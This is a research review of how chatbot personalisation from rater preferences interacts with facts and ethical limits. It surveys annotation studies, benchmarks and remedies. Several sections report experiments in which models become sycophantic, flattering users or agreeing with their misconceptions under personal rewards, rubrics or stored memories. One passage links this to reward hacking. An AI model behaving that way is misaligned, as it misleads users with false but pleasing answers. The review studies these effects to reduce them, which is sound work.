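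In one item, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and annotators judged whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator said yes and later withdrew the answer. Another said that the sentences contradicted each other, then withdrew that answer too, although two of the other three annotators found that annotator's explanation sensible. The only remaining label was "neither", because the text mentions only how low the price might go.

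Annotators withdrew 11% of their own explanations, and 37.6% of items contained at least one error by this definition. Removing the withdrawn answers raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of this second rise is automatic, since removing answers that most people reject leaves answers that most people accept. Real variation remained after annotators withdrew their mistakes, with items averaging 1.5 different labels, compared with 1.76 before.

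The method is slow, taking each annotator about 41 hours over the two rounds, or roughly 20 minutes of work per item. Language models could do some of the checking. Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked least plausible, 46 were errors, compared with 47 when the researchers used the other annotators' judgments and about 15 for random guessing. A newer model might do better. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same two rounds of data to estimate how hard each item is and how annotators consistently differ.

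For chatbot responses, reasons would be most useful in mixed cases, where the same vote could rest on a preference ("it was kinder") or a factual belief ("antibiotics do help with colds"). Community Alignment already has written explanations for many of its choices, so a developer could start with those and ask raters to review them later. This should catch oversights, such as that of the person who missed the almonds. It won't catch someone who sincerely believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, because they will stand by their reason. Other raters could reject it, but if 70% of them share the misconception, most will approve it.

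People's stated reasons can also be a poor guide to how they judge. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce nine experts' scores for business proposals. For seven of the nine, the model was less accurate when edited with the expert's professional background and stated criteria than with the background alone. Adding the expert's reasoning about example proposals also left accuracy below the background-only version for seven experts. The experts answered the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising, and the editing method may work less well with more text. Explanations written at the time of the choice, as in VariErr, are probably more reliable.

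### Separate ratings for accuracy and liking

A simpler approach is to ask raters both which response they prefer and which is more accurate. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the kind but false answer about antibiotics. If 50 of those 70 say the blunt answer is more accurate, they apparently want a different tone, and the developer can give them a kind answer that is also true. The other 20 believe something false, and asking only which response they prefer would not have distinguished them from the 50.

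Raters can judge the same response favourably on one quality and unfavourably on another. Ali and colleagues asked for separate ratings of five qualities, and people rated 20.8% of the responses they found emotionally aware as toxic too. Separate questions may also bring out values that people neglect when choosing between responses. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), people requested truthfulness more than any other value, yet they sometimes picked the answer with more errors.

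An accuracy rating records only what the rater believes. According to *Position*, people tend to think claims that suit their ideology are more probable, so their preferences can influence their accuracy ratings. Many raters also cannot tell whether a medical or legal claim is right.

*Position* therefore recommends that developers treat factual accuracy as a minimum standard and measure it with tests of calibration and forecasting instead of raters' approval. For a single comparison, a developer could list the factual claims in each response, look for evidence on each claim, and mark it as supported, contradicted or unsettled. If neither response contains a contradicted claim, any disagreement between raters is not about an established fact. If only one response contains a contradicted claim, a vote for it should not count as evidence of taste until raters have seen a corrected version.

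Checking works well for errors that somebody can look up, such as those about the Great Wall or invented citations. It works less well when the error lies in emphasis, since two responses can contain only true sentences and still leave opposite impressions. The evidence may also be incomplete. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that a system should at least not increase the factual errors that shape people's preferences, but concedes that judgments about what counts as an error can be uncertain. The rule excludes moral disagreement, which can't be settled by looking up the answer in the same way.

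### Careless raters and groups that really differ

When a few raters disagree with the rest, they may be careless, or they may belong to a group that sees the matter differently. Older statistical methods assume one correct label for each item, so they treat persistent dissent as a sign of incompetence. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, instead allow each group its own correct label. In their model, rater j from group k labels item i as follows:

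- with probability θ_j, the rater gives the group's label, T_ik
- otherwise, the rater picks a label at random according to personal habit.

The model estimates the competence θ_j and the labels T_ik together. Suppose eight raters from a large group call an email polite, and two from a small group call it rude. A method that assumes one correct label would treat the two as probably mistaken and give less weight to their other answers. NUTMEG can infer that the small group finds the email rude if the two raters have been reliable elsewhere. If only one of the two called it rude, the model would use their records to estimate which one had been careless.

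Ivey and colleagues tested the method on 150 simulated raters, of whom 20% belonged to a minority group. NUTMEG's estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes one correct label. The simulation followed NUTMEG's own assumptions, so this was a favourable test. NUTMEG needed more labels to recover the opinions of smaller groups. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy, but at 10% the method needed more than 15.

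Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on real data to predict how different groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of text. Cleaning the labels with NUTMEG improved predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suspect that judgments of offensiveness in that dataset varied from person to person rather than by group. An average-rater baseline with personal deviations could represent individual variation, but NUTMEG cannot, because it assumes that competent members of a group all agree.

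The method also does not check labels against facts. If most members of one group believe that a herbal remedy cures diabetes, NUTMEG will record this as the group's correct label and may give a lower rating to a member who correctly disagrees. It can separate carelessness from shared opinion, but a developer would still have to check whether the shared opinion is true.

### How far ethical judgments differ between groups

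The study by Ali and colleagues suggests that people don't all recognise the same ethical limits, so a developer's choice of raters makes some difference to which breaches they identify. Each of the 1,095 participants rated five responses on each of the five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. To get responses that reflected a range of values, the researchers told the model to answer some prompts as a Republican voter, some as a believer in patriarchy, and others with a focus on empathy or equality.

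Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27.9% more sensitive than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale and are probably differences in odds rather than in average scores.

Toxicity is the closest of the five qualities to an ethical limit. Gender had a statistically significant effect on toxicity ratings, but politics, ethnicity and age did not. People within every group the researchers examined also disagreed a great deal about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing that a rater is a woman or a conservative therefore does little to predict what she will find toxic.

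The researchers then tested what happens when a developer resolves these disagreements before training. They used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models by direct preference optimisation, with five ways of handling raters who disagreed:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
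| Use the first rater only | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information about safety. The amount of data may explain part of the effect, since each response had about three ratings and raters were rarely unanimous. But averaging also left one rating per response and did nearly as well as keeping them all, so quantity probably isn't the whole explanation. If three raters score a response's toxicity as 1, 1 and 4, the rounded average is 2, while the majority rating is 1 and doesn't reflect the third rater's objection.

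How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Models trained on women's ratings were only 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, while the gap between keeping every rating and majority voting was 0.084. The results were scored by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, whose scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. The researchers assumed that less toxicity is better and produced one model for everybody. The experiment is good evidence against discarding minority objections during training, but it does not settle whether someone who finds a response harmless should be able to receive it.

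### Language models as judges where people disagree

Developers increasingly use language models in place of raters, so it matters whether a model can recognise a dispute that it should leave open. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of questions without consensus, drawn from ten datasets and covering seven kinds of disagreement, including moral dilemmas, cultural norms, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. The questions, each with two possible answers, include whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether there are parallel universes. Where a dataset recorded votes, the researchers generally kept only questions on which the more popular answer had at most 70%.

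The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model first answered the questions directly and could call the matter debatable. It then judged two short arguments, one for each side, that another copy of the same model had written, with the option of declaring a tie.

The models were fairly neutral when answering but much more likely to take sides when judging. Every model became less neutral when it compared the two arguments directly. Scoring each argument separately gave mixed results. Models took sides more often on controversial questions and matters of taste, but less often on ambiguous language. As judges, they tended to favour saving more lives in moral dilemmas, and they favoured vegetarianism and watching sport on television.

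A judge may pick a winner because one argument was better, so a verdict is not always a sign of bias. The judges did respond to the quality of reasoning. However, when the researchers staged debates between models, a judge's rate of ties hardly changed with the choice of debaters, which suggests that the rate depended largely on the judge. All five models are old, so their results may not apply to current ones. The finding fits the earlier evidence that a language-model judge picked a winner in most of the comparisons that divided human annotators. A developer who used such judges to label moral disputes could unknowingly label open questions as settled.

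Radharapu and colleagues also acknowledge that people can disagree about which questions have no consensus. Their benchmark includes the question of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, which some people would call a matter of faith and others a factual question with a clear answer. They do not think a model should be neutral whenever people differ, since a developer may want it to take a position on questions such as whether drinking alcohol is legal in a particular country.

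### Whose norms count as prevalent

The best argument for limiting personalisation by prevalent norms is that other people's preferences are at stake too. If someone wants help humiliating a colleague, the colleague is harmed and has no say in how the chatbot adapts. Some limit has to apply, and a norm that most of the public holds has a better claim to authority than the private views of a few developers. Such a norm is also harder for one user to weaken through repeated choices. *Position* adds that developers already accept the principle, since they train models to be more accurate and less biased than people's typical choices would make them.

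However, "prevalent" may only mean "held by the majority". Barreto and colleagues want personalisation to serve people with minority views, yet a filter based on prevalent norms could remove those views first. A few decades ago, most people in many countries condemned same-sex relationships, and in some countries they still do. A filter based on the prevalent norm in such a country would stop a chatbot from giving a gay user respectful advice about his partner. The average rater serves users like him badly, and the filter would prevent the system from adapting to him. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* similarly warns of a "tyranny of averages" when developers combine preferences on controversial values.

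This is a strong objection to using popularity as the only test, but it does not show that personalisation should have no ethical limits. Unlike the gay user's request, the request to humiliate a colleague would harm someone. A developer could therefore apply stricter limits to responses that harm other people and leave users more freedom in their own lives. That would resolve many cases, but not those where people disagree about what counts as harm or who can be harmed, such as abortion and eating meat.

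Another option is to require support from every major group instead of high support overall, much as Community Notes selects notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. Suppose 90% of people belong to a large group and 10% to a small one. If 97% of the large group and 7% of the small group accept a norm, it has 88% support overall. A second norm, accepted by 85% of each group, has 85%. Ranking by overall support would put the first norm ahead, although almost everyone in the small group rejects it. Requiring a majority in each group would keep only the second.

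But someone has to define the groups, and such a rule gives each group a veto. A group united by contempt for another could block a norm against insulting the people it despises. NUTMEG's difficulty with small groups suggests that measuring support among minorities would also be expensive. I expect any workable rule to combine broad support with some judgment about harm, so developers cannot derive the limit from ratings alone.

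### Facts on which experts are divided

Scientific consensus is a better boundary than majority opinion among raters because it depends on evidence that most raters have not seen. The case for enforcing it is strongest where a mistake could hurt someone. According to *Position*, repetition can make a falsehood feel truer, so a model that keeps agreeing with a user's misconception may help entrench it.

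Sometimes, however, there is no consensus to enforce. A developer who treats the leading view as settled could suppress a well-informed minority that later turns out to be right. In tests by Radharapu and colleagues, judges tended to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. A filter based on those verdicts would have marked "yes" answers as errors.

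Disagreement about a factual question does not by itself justify telling each user whichever answer they prefer. Two people who disagree about whether parallel universes exist may both be reasonable, but at least one of them is wrong, and a user's preference for an answer is not evidence that it is true. When experts are divided, an accurate response would report the division and the main evidence on each side. The user's tastes could still determine how long and how technical the explanation is.

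Expert disputes can also be partly about values. Two doctors might agree on how many deaths a cancer screening programme prevents and how many false alarms it causes, yet disagree about whether a healthy 40-year-old should be screened. Someone who dreads a missed cancer could reasonably receive different advice from someone who dreads unnecessary surgery, based on the same figures. A rubric that classed the whole question as factual would not allow the advice to differ, while one that classed it as a matter of opinion would also allow the figures to vary from person to person.

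## Keeping facts and ethical limits out of personalisation

A developer may decide that the figures for cancer screening are matters of fact and that the advice depends partly on values. The system must still give every user the same figures while varying the advice. The developer can work towards this when choosing which comparisons users judge, fitting their personal weights, or selecting the response each user sees.

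### Choosing what users compare

Barreto and colleagues suggest curating the pairs of responses that users judge. If both responses in every pair contain the same facts and differ only in tone, a user's choices carry no information about how much that user values accuracy. As long as accuracy has its own feature, fitting the model to those choices should not change the user's weight on it.

With a shared baseline, that unchanged weight is the average rater's weight on accuracy. In a reward-feature model with the usual penalty, it is zero, so accuracy would not affect the personal reward. Curation therefore works better with an average-rater baseline than with a separate reward function for each person.

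Curation covers only the pairs the developer supplies. If a system also learns from ratings in everyday use, the more flattering response will be false in some of its pairs. Learned features can also mix qualities. If one feature rises with both warmth and unfounded reassurance, a user who picks the warmer of two accurate answers will get more of both.

### Fixed features and limited weights

Developers could also score accuracy and safety separately. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can easily add features for agreed measures such as factuality and safety. A developer could give these features the same weight for everyone and let users' choices change only the other weights.

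Suppose a user asks whether his business plan will make money, and the plan's own figures show that it will lose money. The system has three candidate responses and scores each one by

score = truth + w × fit,

where truth is 1 for an accurate response and 0 for a false one, fit measures how well the response suits the user's taste, and w is the user's personal weight.

| Response | Truth | Fit | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2 | Score at w = 3 |
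|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and blunt | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| False and flattering | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| True and gentle | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The gentle true response scores highest until the personal weight passes 2, when the flattering false one overtakes it, even though the user cannot change the weight on truth. Doubling the weight on truth would only raise this threshold to 4. If the system had not generated the gentle response, the flattering one would score higher than the blunt one at any personal weight above 0.5.

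Without a penalty, a user's fitted weights can grow this large after only a couple of choices, so the developer could cap them. If fit always lies between −1 and 1, keeping the combined size of a user's taste weights below 0.5 guarantees that a true response beats a false one. Capping each weight separately isn't enough, because three tastes with weights of 0.4 each could give a false response an advantage of 2.4. Shrinking all the personal weights in proportion doesn't change the ranking of equally accurate candidates, but when the accuracy scores are noisy, small errors in them can then outweigh real tastes.

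The developer could also restrict the sign of a weight. LoRe's ban on negative weights would prevent the system from rewarding a response for being false, but would still allow a weight of zero on accuracy. The flattering response in the example would then win at any positive w, so the developer would need to set that weight's minimum above zero. This restriction makes most sense for accuracy and safety alone, since people can legitimately take opposite sides on values such as respect for authority. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) drops the ban to allow for such differences.

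### Filtering before ranking

A filter removes unacceptable candidates before the personal ranking begins. Once the flattering but false response is removed, a user with any positive weight gets the gentle true response, and a user with a negative weight gets the blunt true one. No personal weight, however large, can bring the false response back. The developer can enforce ethical limits the same way, for instance by removing any candidate that would help the user humiliate a colleague. If no candidate passes, the system has to generate more or decline to answer.

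Barreto and colleagues argue that the language model acts as a safeguard in best-of-n selection, because if its responses are accurate and ethical, re-ranking them by a personal reward mainly affects subjective matters such as prose style.

Re-ranking cannot introduce a falsehood that none of the candidates contains, but the chance that at least one contains a falsehood rises with the number of candidates. Suppose that 5% of a model's responses contain a false claim the user would like, and that these errors are independent. With four candidates, at least one contains such a claim 19% of the time. With 40, the largest number Barreto and colleagues tried, the figure is 87%, and a system that gives the personal reward a strong weight will then select the false response. A filter that catches 90% of these errors lowers the two figures to 2% and 18%. The safety of re-ranking therefore depends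 on the number of candidates and the quality of the filter as well as on the language model's usual accuracy.

Candidate responses can all be accurate and still differ in slant. If a user who dislikes electric cars asks whether to buy one, an accurate response might begin with the drawbacks or with the savings. A personalised ranking could favour the response that begins with the drawbacks every time he asks about the subject. A filter that checks one response at a time would miss this pattern because each response is accurate.

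### Why training gives less protection

Unlike re-ranking, training on the personal reward changes what the model produces. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty has strength β, the policy that does best overall follows the rule

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score / β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

For a user with a personal weight of 4, the gentle response scores 3 and the flattering but false one scores 4. If the original model writes the flattering response once in 1,000 attempts and the gentle one otherwise, re-ranking four candidates would deliver the flattering one 0.4% of the time, and re-ranking 40 would deliver it 4% of the time. Training with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of the flattering response by e^10, or about 22,000, so the trained model would produce it about 96% of the time. The developer could reduce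 this to 0.3% by setting β to 1, but that would also limit personalisation.

A filter can still check what the trained model writes, but it would have to reject nearly everything. Adding an automated accuracy score to the reward helps only as far as the score is reliable, because training will favour any falsehood it misses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar process behind sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. If agreement earns a high reward, training amplifies it whether or not the user is right.

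An experiment at Meta measured this kind of amplification. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that scored its responses by a rubric. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. For each value, they wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that suppressed it. The rubric that emphasised social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

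The researchers then measured inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. After 1,000 training steps, the rate averaged 39.9% with the emphasising rubrics and 36.9% with the suppressing ones, a gap of almost 3 percentage points, up from 0.3 after ten steps. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result shows a possible effect of a badly specified reward rather than the effect of a typical one. The rubrics were also the same for every user, but a personal reward trained on the choices of someone who likes agreement could cause the same problem.

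The average-rater baseline may also be unsafe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined which responses raters prefer in three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative in 28% of pairs and less agreeable in 20%. When the user had made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the gap widened to 23 points. In Community Alignment, the gap was 1.5 points overall, and raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response on mistaken moral claims. A baseline fitted to Chatbot Arena could therefore flatter everybody, so there is reason to filter candidate responses even for users without a personal profile.

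### What profiles and memories do to accuracy

Commercial chatbots mostly personalise by putting text about the user into the prompt. Controlled studies have tested this method much more than fitted personal rewards, so they provide only indirect evidence about the average-user proposal.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each in the voice of a particular fictional user and designed to draw inappropriate agreement, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using a different user's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the rise. The effect was just as large for high-stakes messages as for medium-stakes ones. It shrank to 3.9 points when a long, unrelated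 conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message.

Real users' histories have had similar effects. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas from Reddit, with and without the students' histories, and checked whether each response found any fault with the asker. A memory profile distilled from the history increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. These figures measure flattery in personal advice and don't cover factual errors.

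The largest effects come from systems that store short notes about users. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked a model a related question with a known answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. For GPT-5.2, they compared the full transcript with three commercial memory systems:

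| What GPT-5.2 received | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

The moral questions came from a dataset that excludes controversial norms, so most people would agree on the answers. This makes the result directly relevant to ethical limits. But the model may have treated the user's stored norm as the standard it was supposed to apply, which is less likely with a question about chemistry.

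Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to memory systems, which tend to record the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction when they shorten conversations. When the simulated user accepted the correction, answer switching on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Accurate notes also helped models that had started with the wrong answer, so both accurate and inaccurate notes influence answers.

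Other benchmarks break the problem down further. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that adding a misleading memory before an objective question reduced accuracy. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes between agreeing with a stored belief, flattering the user's identity, and deferring to the user's claimed expertise. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds a case in which the model confirms a memory it does not have.

The best counter-evidence comes from Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models fictional profiles covering age, education, personality and similar traits. On factual questions, the profiles did not systematically make models more likely to agree with wrong answers. On requests for personal advice, a judge found the personalised response more accepting of the user's view of the problem in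 only 27% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The personalised responses were warmer but more willing to challenge the user.

In debates, by contrast, when a user disagreed with a position the model had taken, the personalised response was more open to the user's view in 73% of comparisons. In ten-round debates with one model, a profile alone did not make the model abandon its position more often, but arguments based on the challenger's personal experience did.

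Differences in what the profiles contained help reconcile these findings. Kelley and Riedl drew traits at random, so their profiles rarely indicated which wrong answer the user favoured, whereas the notes in the memory study recorded the misconception itself. A profile probably harms accuracy most when it includes the user's beliefs about the question. A developer could leave those beliefs out while keeping the user's preferences for length and tone.

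### Remedies that researchers have tested

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, tested a way to switch personalisation off inside the model. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions from 500 users. Half require the user's history, and half are factual questions whose answers should not depend on it. Across four common personalisation methods and three open models, accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 9% to 40%. The researchers built the benchmark to expose this fault, so these figures do not represent accuracy in ordinary use.

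The remedy begins by finding the layer of the network where the user's history most affects the probability of correct answers. A small classifier reads the model's internal state at that layer and estimates the probability p that the history is distorting a fact. If p exceeds a threshold, the system subtracts the change that the history caused:

corrected state = personalised state − (personalised state − state without the history).

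The result is the state the model would have had without the history. Below the threshold, the system keeps the history's effect and shifts the state slightly towards factual or personalised answering, depending on p. The method is a gate like the one that could switch off personal deviations, but it responds to the risk of factual error rather than to disagreement between raters.

The method raised factual accuracy to between 58% and 85%, while accuracy on the personal questions fell by at most 3.6 points. Nudging alone usually added only a few points, so most of the benefit came from removing the history's effect. The test was fairly easy, because the two kinds of question were separate and the classifier could succeed largely by recognising which kind it faced. Some questions need both the history and the facts, such as whether a user's symptoms suggest a particular illness. The method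 also requires access to the model's internal states, which outside developers do not have for closed models.

Sun and colleagues also tested what someone might learn from a personalised system. Small language models played students, and larger ones taught them the answers to 100 factual questions. Students with personalised teachers were on average 10.5% less accurate than those with ordinary teachers, and the remedy recovered 7.0%. The test used no human students, who may be less ready than a small language model to accept a teacher's mistake.

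Simpler remedies change what the model receives. Bensal and colleagues found that storing the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, or summarising the whole conversation, reduced the model's agreement with misconceptions without making it worse at remembering facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for correction.

Models can find it difficult to select the relevant part of a profile. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked six models to predict which of two responses a fictional user would prefer. With the user's full profile, including about 200 statements of values, the best models were right less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, they were right more than 99% of the time, although the researchers had kept only conversations on which a strong model succeeded with that information. When the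 user's values and preferred style pointed to different responses, the models tended to follow style, which is another reason not to rely on a single ranking model to weigh truth against tone.

### Echo chambers as a prediction

In an echo chamber, people mostly encounter views they already hold, and those views harden as a result. Concern about echo chambers has long been one reason for studying sycophancy. But *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers have not clearly distinguished sycophancy from personalisation, so they can count the same behaviour as either a fault or a success.

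The closest measurement comes from Jain and colleagues, who asked participants how well political explanations written with and without their chat history reflected their views. The history raised ratings by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer the participant's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 described participants' politics at least somewhat accurately in 45% of cases, and GPT 4.1 Mini did so in 71%.

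This shows that some personalised explanations move towards the user's views, but not that users' views hardened or that they saw fewer opposing arguments over time. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues in which people searched more selectively when they used language models for political questions, which makes the prediction of echo chambers more plausible. A proper test would randomly assign people to a personalised or an ordinary system for several months, then compare their beliefs and their knowledge of opposing arguments. Until someone runs that test, the measured loss of accuracy is a much stronger argument for limits than the predicted echo chambers.

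### Who draws the limits

Someone has to decide what the filter removes and which weights stay fixed. *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), by Hannah Rose Kirk (who led the PRISM study), Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott Hale, proposes a way to divide this authority. Governments and international bodies would set restrictions that apply to every model in their territory. Companies and other organisations could add their own rules, and users could personalise whatever remained. Users would have a good deal of freedom over tone, format and many questions of value, though how much would depend on the country and the provider. A government that outlawed respectful advice to gay users could enforce its ban through the same structure.

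In practice, developers set most of the limits. OpenAI publishes its own in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) made faithfulness to human intent the foundation, alongside harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should serve what people value, ordinarily treating instructions as the clearest evidence of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and users cannot move. Users can therefore choose their goals and ask for the style they like. Under a 2025 version, which was more specific about facts, models were not to change the factual parts of an answer according to how the user phrased the question.

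In August 2025, OpenAI also reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people from different countries judged responses to value-laden prompts. The company compared their judgments with the Model Spec and revised some passages where the two differed. This gave the public some influence over the default rules, but OpenAI chose which revisions to make, and individual users gained no new control.

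Freedman would have a jury of reward models choose the response. The developer fits personal reward models to a varied group of people, and some of these models serve as jurors. For each user question, the language model writes several candidate responses, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman calls this stage democratic filtering. The main voting rule is instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-choice votes. It handles near-copies of a response well, whereas simpler rules can let them split the vote. The developer can replace jurors as society's values change, and an auditor can see how each juror voted.

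Freedman has tried the method only on simulated jurors, with moral outlooks that she specified for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. On three questions, juries from a single century usually chose the same response under all four voting rules, but juries that mixed the centuries did so on only one of the three. The voting rule therefore matters most when jurors disagree, and the developer still chooses it.

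In democratic filtering, the jury selects a single response, so the user has no choice among the candidates. To combine it with personalisation, a developer could have the jury remove candidates and then rank the rest by the user's own reward. Rankings alone would not show which candidates to remove, since a juror who ranks five offensive responses still puts one of them first. The developer could add a polite refusal to the candidates and remove every response that most jurors rank below it. Facts would still need a separate check, as with votes by human raters.
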